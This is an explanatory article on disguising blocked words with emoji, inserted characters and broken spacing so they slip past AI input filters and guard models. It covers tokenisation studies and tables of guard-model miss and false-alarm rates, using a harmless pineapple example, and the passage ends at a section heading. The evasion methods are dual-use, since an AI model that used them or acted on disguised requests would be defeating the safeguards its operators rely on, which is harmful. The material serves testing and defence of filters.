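# Emoji in place of words, stray characters and broken formatting: how they hide terms from AI input filters

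## What an input filter reads, and three ways to disguise a word

An input filter is a program that checks a message to an AI system before the main model answers it. Companies use these filters to stop requests for dangerous or unwanted material, and many filters react to particular words. People can disguise a word to get it past a filter by replacing it with an emoji, inserting stray characters between its letters, or breaking it up with spaces and layout. These tricks are older than chatbots. Senders of junk e-mail relied on them in the early 2000s, and Chinese internet users have used them to get past censors.

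A disguised word can get past an input filter because the filter and the main model are usually separate programs, and the model may recognise a word that the filter misses. How often this happens depends on the filter, the disguise and the model. A filter that works well on plain text may not work well on altered text, so anyone who builds or buys one has reason to test it on both.

### The path of a prompt

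A pizza chain whose owners won't serve pineapple might run a chatbot with an input filter that blocks the word "pineapple". The filter receives each customer message first and labels it safe or unsafe. Safe messages go on to the target model, the main model that the filter protects, which writes the answer. The target model can still decline, because its developers may have trained it to avoid the topic or the chain may have instructed it to. This is called a refusal, and it is separate from a block by the filter.

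Commercial services follow this path with variations. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails checks each input against all the policies a business has switched on, in parallel to save time, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If the input fails a check, the user gets a message the business wrote in advance, and the service discards the model's inference. If the input passes, the service also checks the model's response. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a similar arrangement for its Azure OpenAI service, where a blocked prompt produces an error code instead of an answer. If the filtering system is down, the request goes through unfiltered.

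Anthropic's classifiers check every request to the Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models. The company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the system may pass a flagged request to a less capable model, with a notice to the user. The classifiers also check text that the user didn't type, such as search results and files.

These differences matter when testing a filter, because a test that records only "no answer" cannot show whether the filter blocked a customer's request for help with pineapple or the model refused it. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation model, treats the safety of a prompt and the presence of a refusal as separate classification tasks. Rerouting complicates testing further. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell whether the full model or a weaker one had answered.

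### Words as numbers, words as pieces

The simplest input filter is a keyword filter, which looks for listed words or patterns. Amazon's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one that blocks exact matches. It accepts up to 10,000 custom entries of up to three words each and has an optional list of profanities. Microsoft also lets businesses choose between their own blocklists and a ready-made one.

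To such a program, a word is a sequence of numbers. The Unicode standard gives every character, emoji or invisible mark a number, called its code point. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines a code point as any value from 0 to 1,114,111 (10FFFF in hexadecimal) and adds that not all of these values have a character. The word "pineapple" is the sequence 112, 105, 110, 101, 97, 112, 112, 108, 101, and an exact-match filter searches the prompt for that sequence. Even a capital P (80) would defeat the filter unless it first converted the prompt to lowercase. Programmers call this kind of preparation normalisation.

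A guard model is a language model or smaller classifier trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the guard model takes in the whole conversation and generates a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". Like other language models, it receives text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. A small spelling change can alter the tokens; *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering text in controlled ways, notes that typing errors split common words into unusual tokens.

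A guard model may learn to react to vocabulary instead of judging what the customer is asking for. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a family of input guard models from the company Astroware AI, warns that a model that relies too heavily on keywords will also block teachers, journalists and security staff who need the same words for legitimate work. The developers tried to prevent this by training on pairs of prompts. For every harmful subcategory, they generated a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent or framing. In a pizza version, the harmful prompt would be "Add pineapple to my order" and the harmless one "I'm allergic to pineapple, so which pizzas can I eat?" A guard model that had learned only the word would block both, and a disguise that hid the word would probably get the first one through.

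### Three disguises

A disguise helps the customer only if the filter misses the word and the target model still recovers it. If the filter recognises the word, it stops the prompt. If neither recognises it, the prompt gets through but the model cannot act on it. Evidence that a disguise works must therefore show that the model understood the word as well as that the filter missed it.

With that condition in mind, here is the blocked word in its plain form and in four altered ones.

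| What the customer types | Code points | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| pineapple | 9 | the whole word |
| 🍍 | 1 | the meaning, without the spelling |
| p.i.n.e.a.p.p.l.e | 17 | all nine letters in order, with eight full stops among them |
| pine apple | 10 | all nine letters in order, with a new boundary |
| "pine" at the end of one line, "apple" on the next | 10 | the same, with a line break as the boundary |

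Pictograph substitution, which replaces a word with an emoji or other picture character, removes the most of the original word. The pineapple emoji has the code point 127,821, and deleting or rearranging characters can't turn that number into the word's nine letters. Software can look up the emoji's official Unicode name, which is "pineapple", but this helps only when the picture stands for the thing it shows. A customer could also type an evergreen tree followed by a red apple and leave the chatbot to work out "pine" and "apple". The lookup would return "evergreen tree" and "red apple", so the filter would also need to work out that together they mean "pineapple".

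Stray character insertion preserves much more of the original word. It adds punctuation, symbols or invisible characters between the letters but keeps the letters in order. If the added characters are full stops, a program can recover "pineapple" exactly by deleting them, but deleting full stops everywhere also damages web addresses and decimal numbers. A zero-width space has a code point but takes up no room on the screen, so a person sees an ordinary "pineapple" while an exact-match filter receives a different sequence of numbers.

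A formatting break changes spaces, line breaks, layout or markup so that a word keeps its letters but no longer forms one unbroken string. Such a break is awkward to undo because the characters that mark word boundaries occur in almost every prompt. Suppose the pizza chain strips out all spaces and punctuation before searching for its blocked word. The filter will catch "pine apple", but it will also find "pineapple" in "We planted pine, apple and cherry trees."

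Broken words can confuse the target model too. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) tests this by putting spaces in a chosen share of the gaps between neighbouring letters, at eleven levels from none to all. "Pineapple" has eight gaps, so "pine apple" fills one-eighth of them. Language models became worse at retrieving information from the altered documents, but their performance did not decline steadily as the number of spaces increased. A tester therefore cannot tell from the number of spaces alone whether a target model will still recover the word.

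### Misses and false alarms

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose the pizza chain, whose house rule makes requests for pineapple unsafe, collects 100 unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. A few of the safe prompts mention pineapple for some other reason. The numbers below are invented.

| | Filter labels unsafe | Filter labels safe | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe prompts | 88 | 12 | miss rate: 12% |
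| 100 safe prompts | 7 | 93 | false alarm rate: 7% |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of unsafe prompts that the filter labels safe. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe prompts that the filter labels unsafe.

Disguises raise the first figure, the miss rate. If customers retyped the 88 blocked requests with full stops between the letters and 40 of them got through, the miss rate would rise from 12% to 52%, and the second row would not change. The chain might respond by blocking every prompt that contains an emoji, which would stop some disguised requests but also block ordinary orders that end with a smiling face.

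Neither rate means much without the other, since a filter that blocks everything never misses. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports both for its smaller model, which had an average miss rate of 9.5% and an average false alarm rate of 4.3% over seven public test sets. The share of real prompts that break the rules also matters. If only 10 prompts in 1,000 asked for pineapple, the invented filter above would catch about 9 of them and wrongly block about 69 of the other 990, so most of the prompts it blocked would be within the rules. Anthropic acknowledges that its Fable classifiers wrongly block some requests, and calls the safeguards "intentionally broad".

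### The same disguises against older filters

Before chatbots, a disguised word had to be understood by a human reader. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* notes that people have little difficulty with the altered words in junk e-mail, while most content filters cannot recognise them.

Many early anti-spam products were keyword filters, and eWeek reported in March 2004 that spammers had got past them with commas, spaces, exclamation marks and deliberate misspellings. Viagra was the most common subject of spam in 2003. Route Fifty's *50 ways to please your lover, and other spam tricks, continue* (2004) reports that the anti-spam company Commtouch counted more than 50 ways spammers had written the name, including one with full stops between the letters.

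John Graham-Cumming, research director of an anti-spam group at the security company Sophos, reported larger counts in *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004). He analysed 28 million spam messages that Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained some kind of trickery, and 20% used a simple kind that included inserted asterisks and spaced-out letters. Other spammers broke up words using HTML, the markup language of web pages. They placed comments, which the mail program does not display, between the letters. In the trick Graham-Cumming considered the nastiest he had seen, according to Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, the sender wrote words vertically in the raw HTML and used tables to reassemble them on the recipient's screen.

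These figures establish that the disguises were common, but it is less clear whether they worked. For *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), Brian Hayes read about 10,000 of his own spam messages and found 113 spellings of the drug's name. He then searched three years of spam, 88,324 messages, for each spelling. The plain spellings were by far the most common, which is odd if spammers needed a disguise to get through. His filter sent nearly all the messages to the junk folder however they spelled the word. This result comes from one inbox and one filter, but it has a plausible explanation. Few legitimate emails have digits and symbols in the middle of words, so a filter that learns from examples can treat the disguise as a warning sign. Graham-Cumming had noticed the same thing, and he predicted that the cleverer spammers would use fewer tricks in 2005.

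Hayes also examined a web page whose author had calculated more than 600 quintillion ways to spell Viagra by combining look-alike letters with inserted characters. Hayes did not believe the figure, because most of those strings would be unreadable to people and machines alike. But he estimated that at least a million readable versions would remain if the insertions were limited to punctuation and spaces. A filter cannot solve the problem by ignoring any number of extra characters because, as Hayes pointed out, it would then also match "vicar general", which contains the letters of Viagra in order.

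Filters for abusive comments had similar trouble. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) found in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that small changes to words could sharply lower the machine-learning tool's toxicity scores.

In China, people have used the same devices to discuss topics the authorities wanted to suppress. Women adopted the nickname "rice bunny", which is pronounced "mi tu" in Chinese, for the #MeToo campaign against sexual harassment. *From #MeToo to #RiceBunny* (2018) describes how they posted it with emoji of rice bowls and rabbit heads, partly to get around online censorship. The emoji stand for sounds, so a filter that translated each one into its name would produce only words for food and an animal.

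A better-known case followed in March 2020, when the Chinese magazine *People* published an interview with Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital. On 30 December 2019 she had sent another doctor an image of a patient's report that mentioned a SARS coronavirus, and her hospital had reprimanded her for spreading rumours. Within hours, the interview disappeared from the magazine's account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and publishing app. Readers began reposting it in altered forms. Some used emoji and braille symbols, which Quartz described as an attempt to make the text harder for censorship programs to recognise. The South China Morning Post's *Censored coronavirus news shows up again as emoji* also reports versions in Morse code and text written backwards, and Hong Kong Free Press (2020) found versions in Latin letters and in the four-digit codes that Chinese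 telegraph operators once used for characters.

None of these outlets measured how long the emoji version stayed up compared with the others. Quartz reported that the altered copies were also disappearing one after another, and Hong Kong Free Press expected this kind of method to work only until the censors caught on. People also posted the interview in a script some 3,000 years old and in an elvish language from J.R.R. Tolkien's novels, which few readers could have understood. The South China Morning Post observed that getting around the censors seemed by then to have become part of the point.

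## What analysis of tokens and model internals shows

Disguising a word changes its tokens as well as its code points. But if changed tokens were enough to hide a word, the target model would miss it too, not just the guard model. Researchers have examined the internals of language models to find out how much of a disguised word remains, mostly using harmless text and general-purpose models.

### From letter pairs to tokens

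Most leading language models use tokens built by byte-pair encoding, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). The method began as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to splitting words. A program splits a large body of text into single characters and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs. It joins the most frequent pair into a new piece wherever the pair occurs, then repeats the count and the join a set number of times. It never joins pieces across a word boundary. As a result, common words become single tokens and rare words stay split into several.

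Suppose the training text contains "apple" six times, "pine" three times and "pineapple" twice, and the program is limited to seven joins. The pairs a-p, p-p, p-l and l-e each occur eight times. If ties go to the pair that comes first in the word, the program makes "ap", then "app", "appl" and "apple". The most frequent pairs left are p-i, i-n and n-e, with five occurrences each, and three more joins produce "pine". An eighth join would make "pineapple", but the program has reached its limit.

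The program tokenises a new message by applying these joins in the order it learned them, as *Between words and characters* (2021) explains. Seven joins turn "pineapple" into two tokens. None of them applies to the dotted form, because a full stop separates each letter from the next.

Many tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters, which affects how they handle the emoji. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and the pineapple emoji takes four: 240, 159, 141 and 141. The toy training text contained no emoji, so the program never learned to join those bytes.

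| Typed form | Tokens in the toy tokeniser | Number |
|---|---|---|
| pineapple | pine, apple | 2 |
| pine apple | pine, space, apple | 3 |
| pinea pple | pine, a, space, p, p, l, e | 7 |
| p.i.n.e.a.p.p.l.e | each letter and full stop separately | 17 |
| 🍍 | four bytes | 4 |

The effect of a break depends on its position. A space between "pine" and "apple" leaves both tokens intact, but a space one letter later, as in "pinea pple", splits "apple".

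### Emoji as fragments

Real tokenisers learn from far more text, including some with emoji, but still rarely give an emoji its own token. In *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,393 single-character emoji and found that the tokenisers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 split more than 97% of them into several tokens. These tokens had little in common with those of the matching word. For example, Llama 3's tokeniser splits "microbe" into "micro" and "be", but the microbe emoji into three unreadable fragments.

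Cui and colleagues infer that emoji are rare in training text, which is plausible because tokenisers merge sequences that occur often. They also argue that emoji offer a separate channel for the same meaning. The lack of shared tokens between emoji and English words is weak support for this, because UTF-8 guarantees it. Every byte of a pineapple emoji is 128 or higher and every English letter is below 128, so the emoji and an English word cannot share a token in a tokeniser that works on bytes. Russian words in Cyrillic script also share no tokens with English words, yet language models can interpret them.

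The number of tokens an emoji is split into also varies widely between models. Li, Meka and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, counted the tokens in 2,735 emoji with skin tones, each made of at least two code points. The average was about 4 tokens in a Gemma 2 model and 10 in Llama 3.2, and one emoji took 26 in a Mistral model. A guard model and a target model from different companies may therefore receive quite different token sequences for the same emoji.

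Some tokenisers lose the emoji altogether. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) tested two small models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing words with related emoji cut accuracy on a set of image captions from 89.1% to 80.9% for ELECTRA-small and from 93.1% to 85.1% for RoBERTa-large. ELECTRA's vocabulary of about 30,000 pieces contains no emoji, so its tokeniser replaces each one with a marker for unknown text, while RoBERTa's tokeniser breaks them into bytes.

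When Aluguvelly added altered sentences, some of them with emoji, to the training data, RoBERTa recovered almost completely, to 92.7%, but ELECTRA reached only 84.7%. Aluguvelly describes the byte fragments as carrying no meaning, yet this result suggests that a model can learn to interpret them. ELECTRA's unknown-text marker would be the same for a pineapple and a slice of pizza, so a model cannot learn from it which emoji was used. A guard model with this kind of tokeniser would have to infer the word from the rest of the message unless another program converted the emoji to text first. The effect also depends on the text, as the emoji lowered each model's score by less than one point on a second, more varied set of sentences.

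### Reading through noise

Inserted characters and misspellings leave more of the word for a model to work with. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) altered the text of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems. A model has to understand a problem to solve it, so a drop in accuracy indicates that the model failed to read the altered text.

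The researchers altered the problems in three ways. To imitate typing errors, they deleted a letter from each chosen word, replaced another, swapped two neighbours and inserted a new letter. They also shuffled the letters within words, and inserted up to three invisible characters after every visible one, including spaces. The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the models solved, with the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode switched off. The numbers in the Qwen3 and Llama names are sizes in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

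| Model | Original text | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | All words shuffled | One invisible character | Three invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
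| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

All five models did about equally well on the original text, so ordinary test scores would not have predicted how much their results differed on the altered text. Human readability would not have predicted the results either. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved nine in ten problems with every word shuffled, though people can barely read them. Llama-3.1-70B solved one in ten when each visible character was followed by an invisible one, a change that people cannot see on the screen. This kind of disguise could defeat the chatbot as well as the filter. Heavy typing errors did the most damage overall, probably because they remove letters that shuffling and insertion preserve.

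Invisible characters break words into tiny tokens and also add meaningless tokens. To separate the two effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models the original problems with every character as its own token. Accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4% for Qwen3-30B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Splitting words at random points lowered each model's accuracy by less than one point. Unfamiliar tokens alone therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the loss caused by invisible characters must have come from the added characters themselves.

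The tokeniser still matters when it merges the added characters with the real ones. When the researchers instead put a visible letter A after each character, Qwen3-30B solved 3.2% of the problems. It did better with two As after each character, which would not happen if only the amount of noise mattered. The tokeniser had often joined a single A to the letter beside it, and when the researchers forced single-character tokens, the advantage of two As disappeared.

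Newer models still have this problem. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on the same kind of maths problem with much lighter alterations. The model's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with simulated keyboard errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding filler text made almost no difference, so the extra length of an altered prompt is unlikely to explain the errors.

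### How a model recovers the word

A model can cope with altered text by writing out a clean copy before answering. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B attempted this in 67.3% of its responses when one invisible character followed each visible one. It solved 49.6% of the problems it rewrote and 33% of the rest. The rewritten problems may simply have been easier to read, but telling the model to remove the noise raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. However, when the researchers shuffled every word, telling the model to rewrite the text lowered accuracy from 40.7% to 34.5%.

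A model has to recover the words before it can write them down, so rewriting cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen3-30B produced "the" as a single token instead of spelling it out, even when the example in its prompt spelled out every word. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model recovers the words internally as it processes the text. They found that some parts of the model focus on the real characters and skip the invisible ones, though they describe this analysis as an initial attempt.

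A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) randomly split words that normally form one token and checked whether the last fragment's hidden state came to resemble the whole word. In Llama 2, the original word was the closest match in the vocabulary in more than 80% of cases by layer 15 of 32, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. When the researchers introduced a typing error instead, the match rate peaked at about 40%.

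A match shows that the word is present in the hidden state, but the model might not be using it. To test this, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models questions split into single characters, located the recovered words in the hidden states, and subtracted them. Accuracy dropped substantially when they subtracted the words from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they started in late layers. This is good evidence that the models rely on the recovered words early in processing.

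Within a model family, larger models handled single-character tokens much better. On one set of easy science questions, these tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 points at 3 billion and 2.3 points at 7 billion. A guard model much smaller than the model it protects may therefore fail to rebuild a broken word that the larger model recovers easily. This is an inference from general-purpose models, and size does not reliably predict the loss across families, since a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters lost 58.4 points.

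Recovery also depends on where the word breaks. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that Llama 2 could rebuild "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" but not from "advance" and "d", where it predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word. They traced successful recoveries to an early layer where attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, carries a signal from the first fragment to the last. When they copied that signal from a run in which the model had rebuilt "poor" into one in which it was failing to rebuild "error" from "err" and "or", the hidden state moved towards "poor". Across thousands of such pairs, copying the signal closed 53% of the gap between failure and success on average. The same two-stage process appeared in all twelve models they studied.

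### Recognising an emoji and acting on it

An emoji contains no letters from the word it replaces, so the model must already associate the emoji with the word's meaning. Cui and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, replaced the sensitive words with related emoji, and asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 whether the emoji conveyed harmful intent. GPT-4o recognised it in 87% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 81%, Qwen2.5-7B in 65% and Llama-3-8B in 41%.

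With only 100 requests, the six-point difference between GPT-4o and Gemini could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4o and Llama could not. A more serious limitation is that there is no comparison with harmless emoji messages, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

The question also directs the model to look for harm, which an ordinary message does not. The pizza chain's chatbot might correctly say that 🍍 means pineapple when asked, and still accept an order for 🍍 that it would have refused if the customer had written "pineapple". In separate tests, Cui and colleagues found that models gave harmful answers to emoji prompts more often than to plain ones. A model could recognise harmful intent in one test and still comply in another, but these results do not show that it recognised the intent when it complied.

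The researchers compared 100 pairs of requests that differed only in whether certain words were replaced with emoji. For each version, they measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with the first token of a refusal. They then subtracted the natural logarithm of that probability for the plain version from the logarithm for the emoji version. A drop from 80% to 40%, for example, would give about −0.69. The values were consistently negative for the three models tested. Because the rest of each request stayed the same, the substitution very probably caused the change, but it is less clear why. A model would have less reason to refuse if it misread the emoji, or if it read them correctly but treated the request as a joke.

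To look for an explanation, Cui and colleagues examined the hidden states for the 100 pairs of prompts. They took the last token's state in the final layer, which determines how the reply begins, and plotted the results with t-SNE, a technique that reduces thousands of dimensions to two while trying to keep close neighbours together. The plain and emoji prompts formed separate groups. The researchers suggest that emoji may move a request outside the region where the model has learned to refuse.

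Some difference is inevitable because the model receives different tokens, but the t-SNE plot cannot show how large it is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that strongly and very weakly separated data can produce identical t-SNE plots. Suppose two points in the same group are 1 apart and two in different groups are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes the actual distances about 10.05 and 10.20. The groups are now barely distinguishable, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture.

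Even a large separation might have nothing to do with safety. Li and colleagues measured the distance between emoji and their written descriptions in the final layer of seven models, using emoji of people and gestures. On a scale where 0 means two hidden states point in the same direction and 1 means their directions are unrelated, the averages for emoji without a skin tone ran from 0.61 to 1.00. So ordinary emoji are also far from the words that describe them. A better test of Cui and colleagues' explanation would be to move the hidden state of an emoji prompt towards that of its plain version, in an intervention like Busigin and Pinter's, and check whether the refusal returns.

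### The search of training text

Cui and colleagues also looked for a cause in the text that models learn from. They searched about 100,000 samples from C4, a public collection of web pages, for 61 emoji that appeared more than 20 times in their own altered prompts. Only 398 samples contained any of them. GPT-4o then judged whether each of these samples was toxic, a label that covered subjects such as gambling, fraud and illegal downloads. By this measure, 20 of the 61 emoji (32.8%) appeared in toxic contexts.

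The 398 entries cover 61 emoji, so a few advertisements could determine the result for any one of them. The researchers report no comparable figure for other emoji or for the words that the emoji replaced, so it is unclear whether 32.8% is high. C4 is only a sample of the kind of text that models are trained on, and the developers of GPT-4o and Gemini have not published their training data. Cui and colleagues therefore write of a "potential correlation".

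Even a firm correlation would be hard to interpret, because exposure to emoji in toxic contexts could have opposite effects. It could make a model more tolerant of harmful requests that contain them, as has been proposed. But it could also teach a model what the emoji stand for, which would help a guard model catch the disguised terms.

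## Controlled tests of guard models with stray characters and broken words

Experiments on general-purpose models suggest that a guard model may fail to read a broken word that a larger target model recovers. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested guard models directly in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They gave 15 models the same prompts before and after small changes to keywords in the prompts, and counted the mistakes.

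### Fifteen models and 200 prompts

Thirteen of the 15 entries were guard models from IBM, Meta, Google, Nvidia and a group of academics. The other two were the general-purpose model Mistral 7B with two sets of moderation instructions. Each entry received 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts in English. The unsafe prompts came from SimpleSafetyTests, a public collection of plainly dangerous requests.

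A program called KeyBERT picked out the keywords in each prompt, and the researchers then altered every keyword in the same way. They put full stops between all the letters ("pineapple" would become "p.i.n.e.a.p.p.l.e"), put spaces between them ("p i n e a p p l e") or split the word in two at a random point ("pinea pple", for example). They also tried damaging the spelling itself by removing the vowels, swapping syllables or substituting look-alike characters.

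The table gives the miss rates in percent, which are also the numbers of prompts missed, since there were 100 unsafe prompts. The last column counts a prompt as missed if at least one of the six alterations got it past the model.

| Model | Plain text | Full stops | Spaces | Split in two | Any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
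| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama Guard | 14 | 28 | 22 | 20 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 18 | 26 | 19 | 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 32 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 6 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 51 |
| MD-Judge | 3 | 28 | 34 | 20 | 64 |
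| Mistral 7B | 13 | 24 | 32 | 19 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's instructions | 2 | 30 | 40 | 12 | 57 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 64 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 29 | 27 | 32 | 64 |

The 15 models' average miss rate rose from 7% on plain text to 13% with split words, 15% with full stops, 16% with spaces and 28% with the vowels removed. Guard models, like the general-purpose models that Zhuo and colleagues tested on maths problems, seem to cope better with extra characters than with missing letters.

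Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of all guard model downloads from the Hugging Face website in early 2025, missed one plain prompt and between two and four of the altered ones. With only 100 prompts, a difference that small could easily be chance. MD-Judge's misses rose from 3 to 34 when the researchers spaced out the letters, an increase too large to be chance.

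MD-Judge is a Mistral 7B model with further training, and the two Mistral entries without that training had the same weakness. All three missed between 24% and 40% of the prompts with full stops or spaces, so the problem probably lies in the underlying model and not in MD-Judge's safety training. Yang and colleagues' results support this, since their Mistral model also did badly on single-character tokens. The three Mistral-based entries did better when words were split in two, which leaves larger fragments, than when they were spaced out.

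The Llama Guard 3 model with 1.5 billion parameters missed 26% of the prompts with added spaces, while the one with 8 billion missed 3%. This fits the idea that small guard models have more trouble rebuilding broken words. But the larger ShieldGemma model missed slightly more plain prompts than the smaller one. Neither ShieldGemma model did much worse with added spaces or full stops, mainly because both already missed more than a quarter of the plain prompts.

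### Several attempts at one request

A customer whose order for pineapple is blocked can retype it another way. The last column of the table estimates the result of such persistence, on the assumption that the person tries all six alterations and the service does nothing to stop them. For Llama Guard 3 8B it is 32%, far above the rate for any single alteration. (The text of the paper gives 30%, which is the figure in the neighbouring column of its results table, so this is probably a slip.)

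This model missed 22% of requests with the vowels removed, 13% with swapped syllables, 10% with look-alike characters, 4% with full stops, 3% with spaces and 2% with split words. If these failures were independent, it would miss at least one version of about 44% of the requests (1 − 0.78 × 0.87 × 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98). The actual figure is lower because a request that gets through in one form is more likely to get through in another. The gap is larger for MD-Judge, which missed at least one version of 64% of the requests, against an expected 90%.

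A test that reports only one miss rate per disguise can't show whether the same requests get through each time. Suppose the pizza chain tries three disguises on ten requests for pineapple, and its filter misses two requests under each, a rate of 20% every time. If it misses the same two each time, a persistent customer can succeed with only those two, and the chain may be able to fix the filter by finding out what is unusual about them. If the three pairs don't overlap, a persistent customer can succeed with six of the ten. The chain can tell these cases apart only if it records the result for each request under each disguise.

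The 32% is also a poor measure of the effect of stray characters and broken words in particular. Full stops, spaces and splits together got at most nine of the 100 requests past Llama Guard 3 8B. Alterations that change the spelling caused most of the failures. With MD-Judge, by contrast, spaces alone accounted for 34 of the 64 requests that got through. Bassani and Sanchez have withheld their test materials for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot check which requests got through under more than one alteration.

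### The same changes to safe prompts

IBM's Granite Guardian models appear to miss almost no unsafe prompts, but their results on safe prompts suggest that part of this success comes from flagging too much. The next table gives false alarm rates, in percent, for these models and three others. The last column is for a typing error that drops one letter from each keyword.

| Model | Plain text | Full stops | Spaces | Split in two | Missing letter |
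|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 3 | 41 | 21 | 18 | 40 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 1 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1 | 29 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 1 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| MD-Judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four Granite models flagged between 14% and 41% of the safe prompts when the keywords had full stops in them, and at least 92% when the keywords had look-alike characters. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the models have learned to treat camouflaged keywords as unsafe whatever the request. IBM trained the Granite models on adversarial prompts, which may have taught them to associate strange spelling with harm.

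That conclusion doesn't hold for keywords broken up with spaces. Granite Guardian 3 8B caught all 100 unsafe prompts altered this way and flagged only one of the safe ones. The 3.1 8B model missed at most one unsafe prompt and flagged at most one safe one. Both models must have recovered enough of the words to tell the two sets apart. The same guard model can therefore recognize words despite one alteration but merely react to the alteration itself in another case, and only tests on safe prompts with the same alteration can show which is happening.

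Few people have a reason to put full stops inside the words of a harmless request, but many make typing errors. The smallest Granite 3 model flagged 40% of safe prompts when each keyword was missing a letter, and 62% when each keyword had a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key. Real messages rarely have a mistake in every important word, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower, but the model might still block a customer's order for a "peperoni pizza".

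Llama Guard 3 8B made the fewest mistakes in total on prompts with inserted full stops, missing four unsafe prompts and raising four false alarms. MD-Judge raised no false alarms but missed 28 unsafe prompts.

### How far these results apply

The unsafe prompts were easy to recognise because they were very explicit. Bassani and Sanchez expect worse performance on subtler requests and warn against taking good results as proof of robustness. Some guard models may have seen the prompts in training, since they had been public since 2023. This is a concern because Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that all ten guard models he tested did substantially worse on new prompts than on public ones.

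KeyBERT adds some uncertainty because it selects words that represent the whole prompt, which may not be the words that trigger a guard model. In "Can you put pineapple on my pizza?", it might choose both "pineapple" and "pizza", while a customer would disguise only "pineapple". Altering extra words gives the guard model more strange text to detect, but it also hides context that could help the model identify the blocked word.

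The researchers also did not send the prompts to a target model. They note that most language models can understand this kind of alteration, but heavy spacing does sometimes make a prompt unintelligible, and a prompt counted as a miss even if no chatbot could have understood it. The miss rates are therefore an upper limit on how often these prompts would have produced a harmful answer.

The study also left out commercial moderation services and languages other than English, and it predates every guard model released since early 2025. Other tests fill some of these gaps, but none separates one disguise from another as cleanly.

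### Hate speech detectors and commercial services

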